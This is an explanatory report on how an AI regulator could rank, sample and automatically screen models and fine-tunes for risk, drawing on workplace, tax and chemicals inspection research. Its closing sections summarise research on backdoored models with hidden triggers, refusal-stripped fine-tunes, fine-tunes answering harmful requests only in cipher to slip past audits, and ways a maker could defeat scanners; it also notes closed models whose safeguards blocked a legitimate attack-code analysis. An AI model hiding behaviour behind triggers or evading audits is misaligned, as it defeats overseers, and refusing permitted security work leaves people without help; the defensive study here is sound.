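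The regulator would add up the reports from all the companies. Suppose one company's chat site has 2.4 million registered users of a model and 300,000 unregistered visitors. A second company sells API access to 4,000 customers, one of which has built an app with 900,000 users.

2,400,000 + 300,000 + 4,000 + 900,000 = 3,604,000 users

If the app's maker failed to report, the total would fall by a quarter, because the API company would count the whole app as one customer. Some double counting would remain because some people may use both the site and the app, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to be minor.

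The researchers suggest that companies should have to report once they have thousands of users, a threshold they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. Both figures are guesses because hardly any data exists, and the researchers would collect reports for several months before fixing the thresholds. They don't say whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Surveys would be a poor substitute, as most people know which app they use but not which model and version it runs on.

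A user count leaves out people affected by a model without using it, such as a job applicant whose application it sorts. It also gives a low rank to a model that runs part of a power grid but has only ten operators. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who run a model privately, on the grounds that they are too few to affect a total in the millions. That is reasonable for political bias, but someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to run a model privately.

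### Downloads as a substitute for users

An office without user reports will be tempted to rank models by download counts, which are free and public. The counts are extremely uneven. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-2026 report, 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads. That is about 44,000 of the 2.96 million models on the site. 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

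Regulators could therefore easily shorten the list by reviewing only the most downloaded models, though downloads are poor evidence of how much a model is used and worse evidence of how dangerous it is. If new variants followed the same download pattern, the most popular 1.5% of the example office's million would be 15,000. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 938 reviewer-days and cover nearly all the downloads.

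Many downloads come from software that fetches a model automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence* cites the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, which keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. If 1,000 organisations ran a test like that once a day, they would add 365,000 downloads a year without adding any users. But a cloud company might download a model once and serve it to a million people. Models that developers host themselves may have no public downloads.

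Old models also keep accumulating downloads. The AI Wire reports that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022 and none from 2026. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, and it can't generate text. To reduce the distortion from older models, *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts only downloads within a year of a model's release. In some analyses it also credits a derivative's downloads to its base model, which would suit an office that reviews models by family.

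Estimates of how many models pass a download threshold differ. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, while Hugging Face's percentages imply only about 426,000 a year later. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two must be counting differently. If an office reviewed only models with more than 200 downloads, its list could be twice as long under one method as under the other.

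A single download by the wrong person may be enough to cause harm. A deepfake adapter trained on one woman's photographs can ruin her life with a dozen downloads. A regulator can reasonably use download counts to decide which of two similar models to review first, but it shouldn't clear a model because few people have downloaded it.

### Open and hosted models

How people get access to a model determines what a regulator can do after finding a problem. In September 2026 a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer of a hosted model could comply by switching the model off, adding a filter or blocking a customer. The developer of an open-weight model could take down only its own download page.

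Hosted models reach more people than open ones. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla report in which open models account for 20% of token usage. A fault in a popular hosted model could harm many people before anyone withdrew the model. Withdrawal also comes too late if someone has already stolen the weights or trained another model on the outputs.

Whether a model is open-weight or hosted affects the timing of a review more than the need for one. The office needs to review an open-weight model with dangerous abilities before release, because afterwards it can only warn people. For a hosted model, the office could allow release with monitoring and finish its review later, accepting some harm in the meantime.

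Regulators can also exempt open-weight models from review, as the American government reportedly planned to do in its voluntary testing framework. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for pre-release tests of whether advanced models could carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). That month, officials reportedly told AI companies that it wouldn't apply to American open-weight models. Within days, the administration was preparing to include those at the frontier of capability, according to a WIRED report cited in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). On 10 September the White House still hadn't published the framework, CBS News reported, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had made the change.

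Under the first version, the government would have tested models that a developer can withdraw and skipped open models, which nobody can withdraw. If anything, it should have prioritized the open ones.

Openness is not a danger in itself. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. According to The AI Wire, the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Regulators can safely review an open model with weak abilities later, even though no one could recall it.

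### Ranking developers instead of models

A regulator could also rank the companies that make models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating advanced AI based on the characteristics of the large companies that develop it, such as their spending on AI research and development, instead of on the properties of each model.

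A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its range of models, and a regulator that selects companies by spending doesn't have to decide whether each update counts as a new model. Reviewing one public model would also miss some company-wide risks, such as poorly guarded weights or unreleased models with too much freedom on the company's own network. Assigning one full-time reviewer to each of the ten largest developers would take 2,000 of the example office's 6,000 reviewer-days.

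California's $500 million revenue test already helps regulators choose which models to review, but a spending test would be better because it would also cover well-funded start-ups with few customers.

Both tests miss small developers, who can also release dangerous models. They rarely train a frontier model from scratch, but they can fine-tune one cheaply, and small groups can build specialised biology models. Hugging Face's mid-2026 report counted 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on home computers. Qwen itself had published only 54 of them, so a rule that applied only to its own releases would cover 0.2% of those files. Röttger and colleagues also point out that a company with few staff and little revenue may still reach many users.

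Ranking developers is therefore a good way to choose which companies to supervise continuously, but the office would still need another method for the models and fine-tunes that other people upload.

### Combining the scores

Once the office has scored models on several criteria, it needs a rule to rank them, and different rules give different rankings. Suppose it scores three models from 1 to 5 on capability, reach and irreversibility, where 5 for irreversibility means the weights are public. The first is a popular open-weight chatbot with modest abilities, the second is a little-used open-weight biology model, and the third is a frontier model that its developer hosts.

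| | Capability | Reach | Irreversibility | Sum | Product | Sum with capability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Biology model | 5 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| Hosted frontier model | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The chatbot ranks first by both the sum and the product of the scores, although it is the least capable of the three models. Its high scores for reach and irreversibility make up for its low score for capability. If the office instead reviews every model with a 5 for capability, it selects the other two but not the chatbot.

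Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point stands for a tenfold increase in what it measures, say from 100,000 users to a million. The scores are then logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities:

log(a × b × c) = log a + log b + log c

But a step up in capability might matter more than a step up in reach. If a step in capability multiplied the possible harm by 100 instead of 10, capability should count double, and the chatbot would drop to last place. The biology model overtakes the chatbot once capability counts for more than 1.33 times as much as each of the other criteria, and the frontier model overtakes it above 1.67. Nobody knows the right weight. A regulator could estimate it from years of inspection results, but AI regulators have hardly any yet.

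Multiplying the scores is harder to justify, because raising any score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. If a reviewer raised the frontier model's irreversibility score from 1 to 2, perhaps because the developer's security was poor, its product would rise from 20 to 40 and it would rank above the biology model.

The rule based on capability is better for choosing which models get a full review, because a model without a dangerous ability can't cause a catastrophe, however widely it is used. The office could then review the selected models in order of irreversibility, starting with any whose weights are about to become public. The chatbot needs a different and cheaper check, for political bias or bad medical advice, and reach is the right criterion for choosing which models get that check.

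The rule works only if the capability score measures the right ability. The biology model gets its 5 because someone has tested it on biology. On the four general benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues used, it would probably get a 1. It would then come last under all three formulas, and the office would never review it.

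## Drawing a sample for inspection

A regulator that reviews only the highest-ranked models won't learn whether the low-ranked ones are ranked correctly. To find out, it has to check some of those too, and it can choose them by sampling. Regulators draw samples either to estimate how common a problem is or to find as many cases of it as they can, and a sample that works well for one purpose usually works badly for the other.

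### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every variant on the office's list has the same chance of being chosen. The example office numbers its list, has a computer draw 400 numbers and checks those variants. We assume that a check takes one reviewer-day, far less than a full review, and always detects a dangerous variant. The 400 checks use one-fifteenth of the year's staff time.

If a share p of all variants is dangerous, a randomly drawn variant is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one dangerous variant is therefore

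1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the example office p is 0.001, so the chance is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%. The office would find nothing in about two years out of three. It would need about 3,000 checks, half its capacity, for a 95% chance.

Finding no dangerous variants in a sample still puts an upper limit on how common they are. Under the rule of three, after n checks without a case, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true share, p, is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. At this limit, a sample of n would have a 5% chance of containing no cases. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit for 400 checks is 0.75%, so an office that found no danger in 400 models could still be facing 7,500 dangerous variants in a million, seven and a half times as many as the example assumes.

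Real checks also miss some dangerous variants. If a check recognised only 80% of them, the chance of finding one would fall to 27% and the upper limit would rise to about 9,400.

Estimating how many dangerous variants there are takes a much larger sample. If the office checked 10,000 variants and found ten dangerous ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 480 to 1,840 per million, and the checks would have taken 20 months. Random samples are far better at measuring common faults. If 30% of medical fine-tunes had lost some of their parent model's refusals, checking 400 of them would estimate that share to within about 4.5 percentage points.

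### Stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a stratified sample, the office divides the list into groups, called strata, and draws from each separately. Suppose half of the 1,000 dangerous variants lie in a known group of 10,000, such as variants whose uploaders advertise having removed the refusals. One in 20 variants in that group is then dangerous, so 400 checks there would find about 20 dangerous variants. The same number of checks spread over the whole million would find 0.4 on average.

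From the 20 dangerous variants it found, the office learns nothing about the other 500, which are scattered among 990,000 variants that look harmless. As it moves more checks out of the group, it learns more about the variants outside it but finds fewer dangerous ones.

| Checks in the group | Checks outside it | Dangerous variants found, on average | Upper limit outside the group if the office finds none there |
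|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 20 | Unknown |
| 200 | 200 | 10 | 14,850 |
| 36 | 364 | 2 | 8,160 |
| 4 | 396 | 0.4 | 7,500 |

The last row shows what a simple random sample would give on average. The third row follows the standard rule for estimating a total as precisely as possible, which allocates checks to each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For a yes-or-no result, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

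In the group: 10,000 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2,180

Outside it: 990,000 × √(0.0005 × 0.9995) ≈ 22,100

The office should make nine out of ten checks where it expects to find almost nothing if it wants to estimate the total number of cases, but it should make no checks there if its goal is to find cases.

A risk-weighted sample does the same for individual variants. A variant's chance of selection rises with its risk score, but even the lowest-scoring variant has some chance. The finds overrepresent risky variants, so the office has to correct for this when it estimates the total. The usual correction, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, counts each find as 1 ÷ (its chance of selection).

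Suppose the office makes 300 checks in the group and 100 outside it each year. A variant in the group has a 3% chance of selection, so each find there counts as 33. A variant outside has a 1 in 9,900 chance, so each find there counts as 9,900. In about 19 years out of 20, the office would find none outside the group and estimate the total at about 500. In the other year, it would find one and estimate the total at about 10,400. Over many years the estimates would average out to the true 1,000, but each year's estimate would be badly wrong.

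The office could also weight each variant's chance of selection by its downloads. Downloads are so concentrated that about 397 of 400 selections would come from the 15,000 most popular variants. That sample would estimate how often people who download a model get a dangerous one, rather than how many dangerous models exist.

Sometimes a regulator already knows there is something to find. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) gives the example of customs officers who have a risk profile for each of the 5,000 containers on a ship and a credible tip that one holds contraband. If they only want to find it, they should open the likeliest containers first. Likewise, a regulator with a credible tip about one model family has no reason to pick models from that family at random.

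### How much regulators gain by targeting

The best evidence on targeting comes from American workplace safety, where some inspections were assigned at random. From 1999 to 2014 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates each year, about 3,500 on a primary list and 7,000 on a secondary one. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked a random subset. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces the software picked with those it didn't, using about 16,000 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

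That figure may be too high. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 per inspection, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because it doesn't adjust for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the comparison workplaces. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented using the lower figure and $1,400 using the higher one.

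The researchers then used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, and nearly as many by choosing those where the most injuries were likely. They value the gain at up to $850 million over the decade. OSHA's lists did worse partly because they used injury rates from two years earlier, and as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a workplace with a bad record isn't necessarily dangerous today.

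For OSHA, the difference between the most dangerous workplaces and those where inspection helps most was small. It could be large for AI models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after a review, so reviewing a less dangerous hosted model could prevent more harm.

Water regulators could gain even more, by one estimate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10% of them a year. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained a model on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail, based on their location, industry and inspection history. They scored every facility and compared four ways of reallocating the inspections. According to Stanford University's *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018), inspectors could catch up to seven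 times as many violations if they were free to go anywhere. With realistic constraints, such as each state's budget and a minimum chance of inspection for every facility, they could catch twice as many.

The lower figure is the one to plan with, and even that is only a prediction, since nobody carried out the reallocated inspections. The model also extrapolated to facilities that no inspector had visited from data on facilities that inspectors had chosen to visit. The OSHA estimates are more trustworthy because they rest on random assignment. The EPA has nevertheless adopted the approach. Its National Targeting Center offers predictive models to state and regional regulators, according to E&E Lab, a research group that works with it.

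### How targeting reinforces its own blind spots

If a regulator uses the problems it has found to decide where to look next, its first guesses can become permanent, because it finds problems only where it looks. Suppose the example office makes all its 400 checks in the known group every year. After five years it has about 100 dangerous variants on record, all from that group. A risk score trained on those records would rate everything else as safe, although half of the dangerous variants are outside the group.

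*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves how far such feedback can go. In its model, a police officer chooses which of two areas to visit each day by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each crime recorded in area B. The officer puts the ball back, visits the matching area and, if they find a crime there, adds another ball of the same colour.

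If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the officer eventually spends almost all the time in B, even though A has nearly as much crime. If the officer instead picks an area at random each day, the records converge on the true rates.

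Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer goes. Area A has 47.6% of the crime in this example. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it would get 46.4% of the visits if residents' reports had half the weight in the records, and 37.6% if they had a tenth. An AI office can get the same benefit from complaints, incident reports and outside researchers' warnings if they cover models it hasn't been checking. Some harms will produce few complaints. For example, a person who receives a convincing phishing message has no way of knowing which model wrote it.

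Relying on records that regulated companies supply themselves creates another blind spot. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, OSHA inspected many safe firms because it relied on injury rates, and it missed firms that reported inaccurately or whose hazards hadn't yet hurt anyone. To catch inaccurate reports, OSHA audited a random sample of injury reports against the workplaces' own logs and added some workplaces to its target lists because their reported rates were suspiciously low, according to Johnson and colleagues' online appendix. An AI office could do the same with developers who declare training compute just below a threshold.

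### Reserving a random share

The standard remedy is to choose a fixed share of inspections at random, regardless of risk score. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, has long run separate programmes for random and risk-based audits. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to declare, and picks other returns by risk to recover money.

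*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one programme could do both. It used the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. For each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and then estimated the average under-reporting in the whole population. The algorithm chose at random for the first two years, and it received results a year late, as happens in practice. The paper repeated the test with 20 different subsets of the data.

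| How the algorithm chose | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate (bias) | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

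Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the bias by more than half and lowered revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into bins of similar predicted risk. It picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average risk, then picks a return at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson correction removes the bias. The estimates still varied widely from run to run, for the same reason as in the example office. An agency whose law requires unbiased figures may accept this variation, but a small office that needs a usable number every year would probably do better with the simpler 10% rule.

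Choosing only the returns with the highest predictions found at least as much money as any other method, so the feedback loop did little to reduce detection here. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the algorithm kept exploring by accident, because the mix of returns changed enough from year to year and the predictions were wrong often enough. They warn that this may not hold in a larger population.

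An AI office would be unwise to count on such accidents. Nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200, which gave the algorithm many cases to learn from. In the example office, only one random check in 1,000 finds a dangerous variant. If the office reserved 10% of its 400 checks a year for random selection, those 40 would find a dangerous variant about once every 25 years.

A random share this small works better when the office concentrates it on a few groups of models each year. If 5% of an overlooked group of 10,000 voice-cloning models were dangerous, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95). If the office divided its million variants into 100 groups of that size, checking 60 in each would take all 6,000 of its reviewer-days. At 600 days a year, it could check every group within ten years, starting with those it had never checked.

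Regulators could also make every selection partly random. Insurers usually investigate the claims that their models rate as most likely to be fraudulent. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations that this practice can prevent a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. Drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud, appeared to solve the problem, though the paper only conjectures the conditions that guarantee this.

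If the example office's predictions were right, this rule would give the even split in the second row of the earlier table, because there are 500 dangerous variants inside the group and 500 outside it. If the office underestimated the risk outside the group by a factor of ten, only 36 of its 400 checks would go there. It would still correct its error, but more slowly. A fixed random share doesn't depend on the predictions, so it is safer for a new office whose predictions are poor.

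### A legal minimum

European chemicals law requires the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check a minimum share of the safety dossiers that companies submit when they register substances. The minimum was originally 5%. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (European Commission, 2020) raised it to 20%, because earlier reviews suggested that many dossiers broke the rules. The regulation gave the agency until the end of 2023 to meet the new minimum for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, and until the end of 2027 for the rest. Because each tonnage class has its own minimum, the agency can't reach its total by checking only the easier class.

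ECHA must give priority to dossiers that meet certain criteria, "but not exclusively". Under its 2014 strategy for applying the 5% rule, *Safer chemicals*, it looked first for substances with suspected data gaps and high exposure. It also selected a small portion at random, so that no company could be certain of escaping a check. Dossiers picked at random get a full check, according to the Chemical Industries Association's *What is dossier evaluation?*, whereas the 2014 strategy matched the scope of other checks to the suspected problem. This division is sensible because a random sample is meant to reveal problems that nobody suspected.

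Checks of chemical dossiers often find faults. Britain has run its own version of the scheme since leaving the EU. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* shows that six of the 13 checks the British regulator completed on new substances that year led to a draft decision. A 20% sample would quickly reveal faults this common.

Checking 20% of a million variants, or 200,000, would take the example office 33 years. A legal minimum makes more sense for a short list of models with identifiable developers. If 36 new models a year crossed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a fifth would be about seven, and reviewing those seven in full would take 700 reviewer-days. The law could require the office to pick two of the seven at random.

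### Deterrence

Inspections can also influence people who never get one. In the simplest theory, someone considering whether to break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of inspection × penalty

Suppose a developer would save €1 million by skipping a required safety test, and the regulator inspects one developer in five and always detects a skipped test when it inspects. A fine of more than €5 million should deter the developer. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion. With a one-in-five chance of inspection, the expected penalty would be €6 million.

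The calculation is very different for someone who uploads a fine-tune. With 400 random checks among a million variants, the chance of inspection is 0.04%. To deter an uploader who gains €1,000, the fine would have to exceed €2.5 million. If the office could identify and reach only one offending uploader in 100, the fine would have to exceed €250 million, which hardly any individual could pay. Many uploaders are anonymous or live abroad, and some aren't seeking money. Often the most severe consequence they face is that the hub deletes the file, and they can upload it again under another name. The threat of a penalty works better on the companies that host models, because the office can find them and they have something to lose.

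A higher chance of inspection deters only those who know about it. In the appendix to their OSHA study, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for the primary list. Those just above were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next. Yet among workplaces OSHA didn't inspect, injuries were no lower above the cut-off than below it. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so the uninspected ones had little reason to respond.

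People who know how a risk score works can manipulate it. The Stanford researchers warn that facilities might alter the data they report, or relax their standards once they realise that the algorithm is unlikely to pick them. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had manipulated their reported injury rates to fall just below OSHA's cut-offs. The cut-offs usually changed every year and applied to data from two years before, so managers could hardly have aimed for them. An AI office could therefore announce how many developers it will inspect at random each year but keep its exact cut-offs private.

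### Single variants that could do enormous harm

Sampling works for problems with many cases. When there is only one case, the chance of drawing it equals the share of the list that the office checks. The 400 random checks would have a 0.04% chance of including one particular variant. If that variant were in the known group and the office made all 400 checks there, the chance would be 4%. The office would have to check 950,000 variants at random to have a 95% chance.

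This matters because a single variant could account for most of the harm. Suppose 999 of 1,000 dangerous variants would each cause €1 million of damage, and the last would help someone start an epidemic that cost €100 billion. The office checks the known group, finds 20 ordinary cases and concludes, correctly, that a typical dangerous variant does €1 million of damage. Even if it knew there were 1,000 of them, it would put the total at €1 billion, about 1% of the true figure. The rule of three wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it limits how many dangerous variants there could be but not how much damage each could do.

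To find the variant that could help start an epidemic, the office would have to work out which base models have enough knowledge of biology to make such a variant possible, and test those models before anyone can download the weights.

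## Screening models automatically

People do the checks in a sample, and if each check takes a day, the example office could check at most 6,000 of its million new variants a year. Software can check all of them, though less thoroughly. A screen is a cheap automated test that determines whether a variant goes to a human reviewer. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous variants that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears. A screen with 99% specificity therefore raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless variants.

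An office would normally run several screens, from least to most expensive, starting with a check of the model's file and ending with an AI agent that questions the model.

### Files and documentation

The first scan protects the office's own computers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can hide malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such code before anyone opens the file. Microsoft scans the most prominent models on its Foundry service this way, though it doesn't give a detection rate. Newer file formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and some labels, which removes most of this risk.

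A file can pass a malware scan and still contain a dangerous model, because harmful training changes only the model's weights, which are just numbers.

Next, a language model can read each variant's model card and fill in a form with the parent model, the training data, the intended use and any claim that refusals were removed. Assuming that a card averages 1,000 tokens and that reading costs ten cents per million tokens, a million cards would cost $100 to read. This step catches people who advertise what they did, such as the makers of the 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. It misses uploaders who lie or write nothing, and about a third of the site's models have no card.

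### Short tests of refusals and abilities

A refusal test sends the variant a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how many it answers. Another AI model, called the judge, usually classifies each reply as harmful or harmless, because there can be millions of replies, too many for people to read.

Even a short test can detect a large drop in refusals. The clinical assistant described earlier refused 57.5% of harmful requests, compared with 87.0% for its base model. Suppose the office sends 50 harmful requests to every derivative of that base model and flags any that answers 13 or more. A derivative that still refuses as often as the base model has a 1% chance of being flagged, while one that refuses as rarely as the clinical assistant has a 99% chance. If the refusal rate has dropped by only ten percentage points, the chance is 36%.

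The office can often stop before the fiftieth request. A model that no longer refuses anything reaches 13 answers after 13 requests, and a model that has already refused 38 can no longer reach 13. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops a statistical version of this idea, ending a test as soon as the results are reliable enough.

To measure abilities, an office can use an adaptive test, which chooses questions to suit the model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes each question by its difficulty (b), how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (a) and the chance of guessing the answer (c). In the standard formula, a model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

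P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025), every model starts with the same ten questions, which give a rough estimate of its ability. The program then keeps choosing the question that is most informative about a model of that ability. For a question that can't be answered correctly by guessing, the information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. For the same a, a question the model has an even chance of getting right is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of getting right (0.25 against 0.0475). *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that its method needs 90% fewer questions while maintaining overall performance.

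The drawback of adaptive tests is that someone must first calibrate the questions by giving them to many models. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that calibrated questions may not exist for safety-critical tasks. An office could use adaptive tests for general ability now, but would still need fixed sets of requests to test refusals. For these, it could draw on existing safety evaluations. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144, but warns that many cover very narrow topics and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

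### Comparing a derivative's internal activity with its base model's

A model's activations are the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts these numbers even when the model is reading about something else. Their method has four steps:

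1. Give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 random texts, and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
2. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences for each of the five positions.
3. Translate the average differences into the words they most resemble. Also add a magnified difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which makes its output resemble its training data.
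4. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning and can send both models five prompts to check.

One test model acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

One AI agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. Another agent, which could only chat with the models, identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

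The traces are much weaker when the training is less narrow. The kind of broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left almost none. When Minder and colleagues added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training data, the agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tune's subject. Their main results don't include a false-alarm rate, and it isn't clear what would count as a false alarm, because the method shows what a fine-tune is about, not whether it is harmful. An office could use the method to check model cards. For example, if a card describes a cookery assistant but the activations suggest stock trading, a reviewer should examine the model.

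The comparison requires the weights of both models, so the office has to know which model is the parent. For the 700,000 variants a year that arrive without a declared parent, the office would first have to identify it from the weights.

### Scanning for hidden triggers

Someone can train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase, called a trigger, appears in the prompt. An ordinary refusal test would almost never include the phrase. Several research groups have therefore built scanners that look for signs of an unknown trigger.

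Microsoft's scanner relies on these models tending to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model reproduce some of those examples. The scanner collects suspicious-looking fragments from the output, then tests whether each one draws an unusual share of the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. It then produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

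According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter would reveal it in freely generated text, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with Harry Potter. The test covered a single model and only the first stage of the scanner's method, so the result is only a reason for caution.

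Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the model at all. He subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. He then compares each token's score with its scores in a few ordinary fine-tunes of the same base:

standard score = (suspect's score − average ordinary score) ÷ standard deviation of the ordinary scores

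In one test model, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary test cases and flagged none of six clean models. These models were all tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million weights each. Other methods that use only the weights have done worse on larger models. Khilar cites a drop in score from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A maker who knows how the test works can also defeat it.

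For image models, *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters by trying every token in the vocabulary. It flagged 96.6% of the adapters with hidden triggers, but also 11% of the harmless ones.

### AI agents that question the model

An AI agent can investigate a fine-tune by following up suspicious answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent a fine-tune's training data, the fine-tuned model and the original model. The agent could read training examples, question both models, write code and run a test of 330 harmful prompts. It then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes.

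Using all its tools, the agent detected the harmful fine-tunes in 56.2% of audits and raised false alarms in 1% of audits of the harmless ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the refusal test alone detected 19.4% and reading the training data alone 23.1%. The researchers had deliberately chosen fine-tunes that evade simple checks. Some answered harmful requests only in a cipher, which the agent worked out from the training examples. The refusal test should do much better on an ordinary "uncensored" model, whose maker isn't trying to hide anything.

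The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. The researchers had only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If they had allowed none, the detection rate would have been 6.2%.

Combining several audits made the results steadier. Ten agents audited each fine-tune, and an eleventh reviewed their findings. They used only the training data and questions to the models, and detected 49.4% with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%.

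Most uploaders don't publish their training data, so this kind of audit best suits companies that fine-tune closed models for their customers. A regulator could ask those companies to run the audits and report the results.

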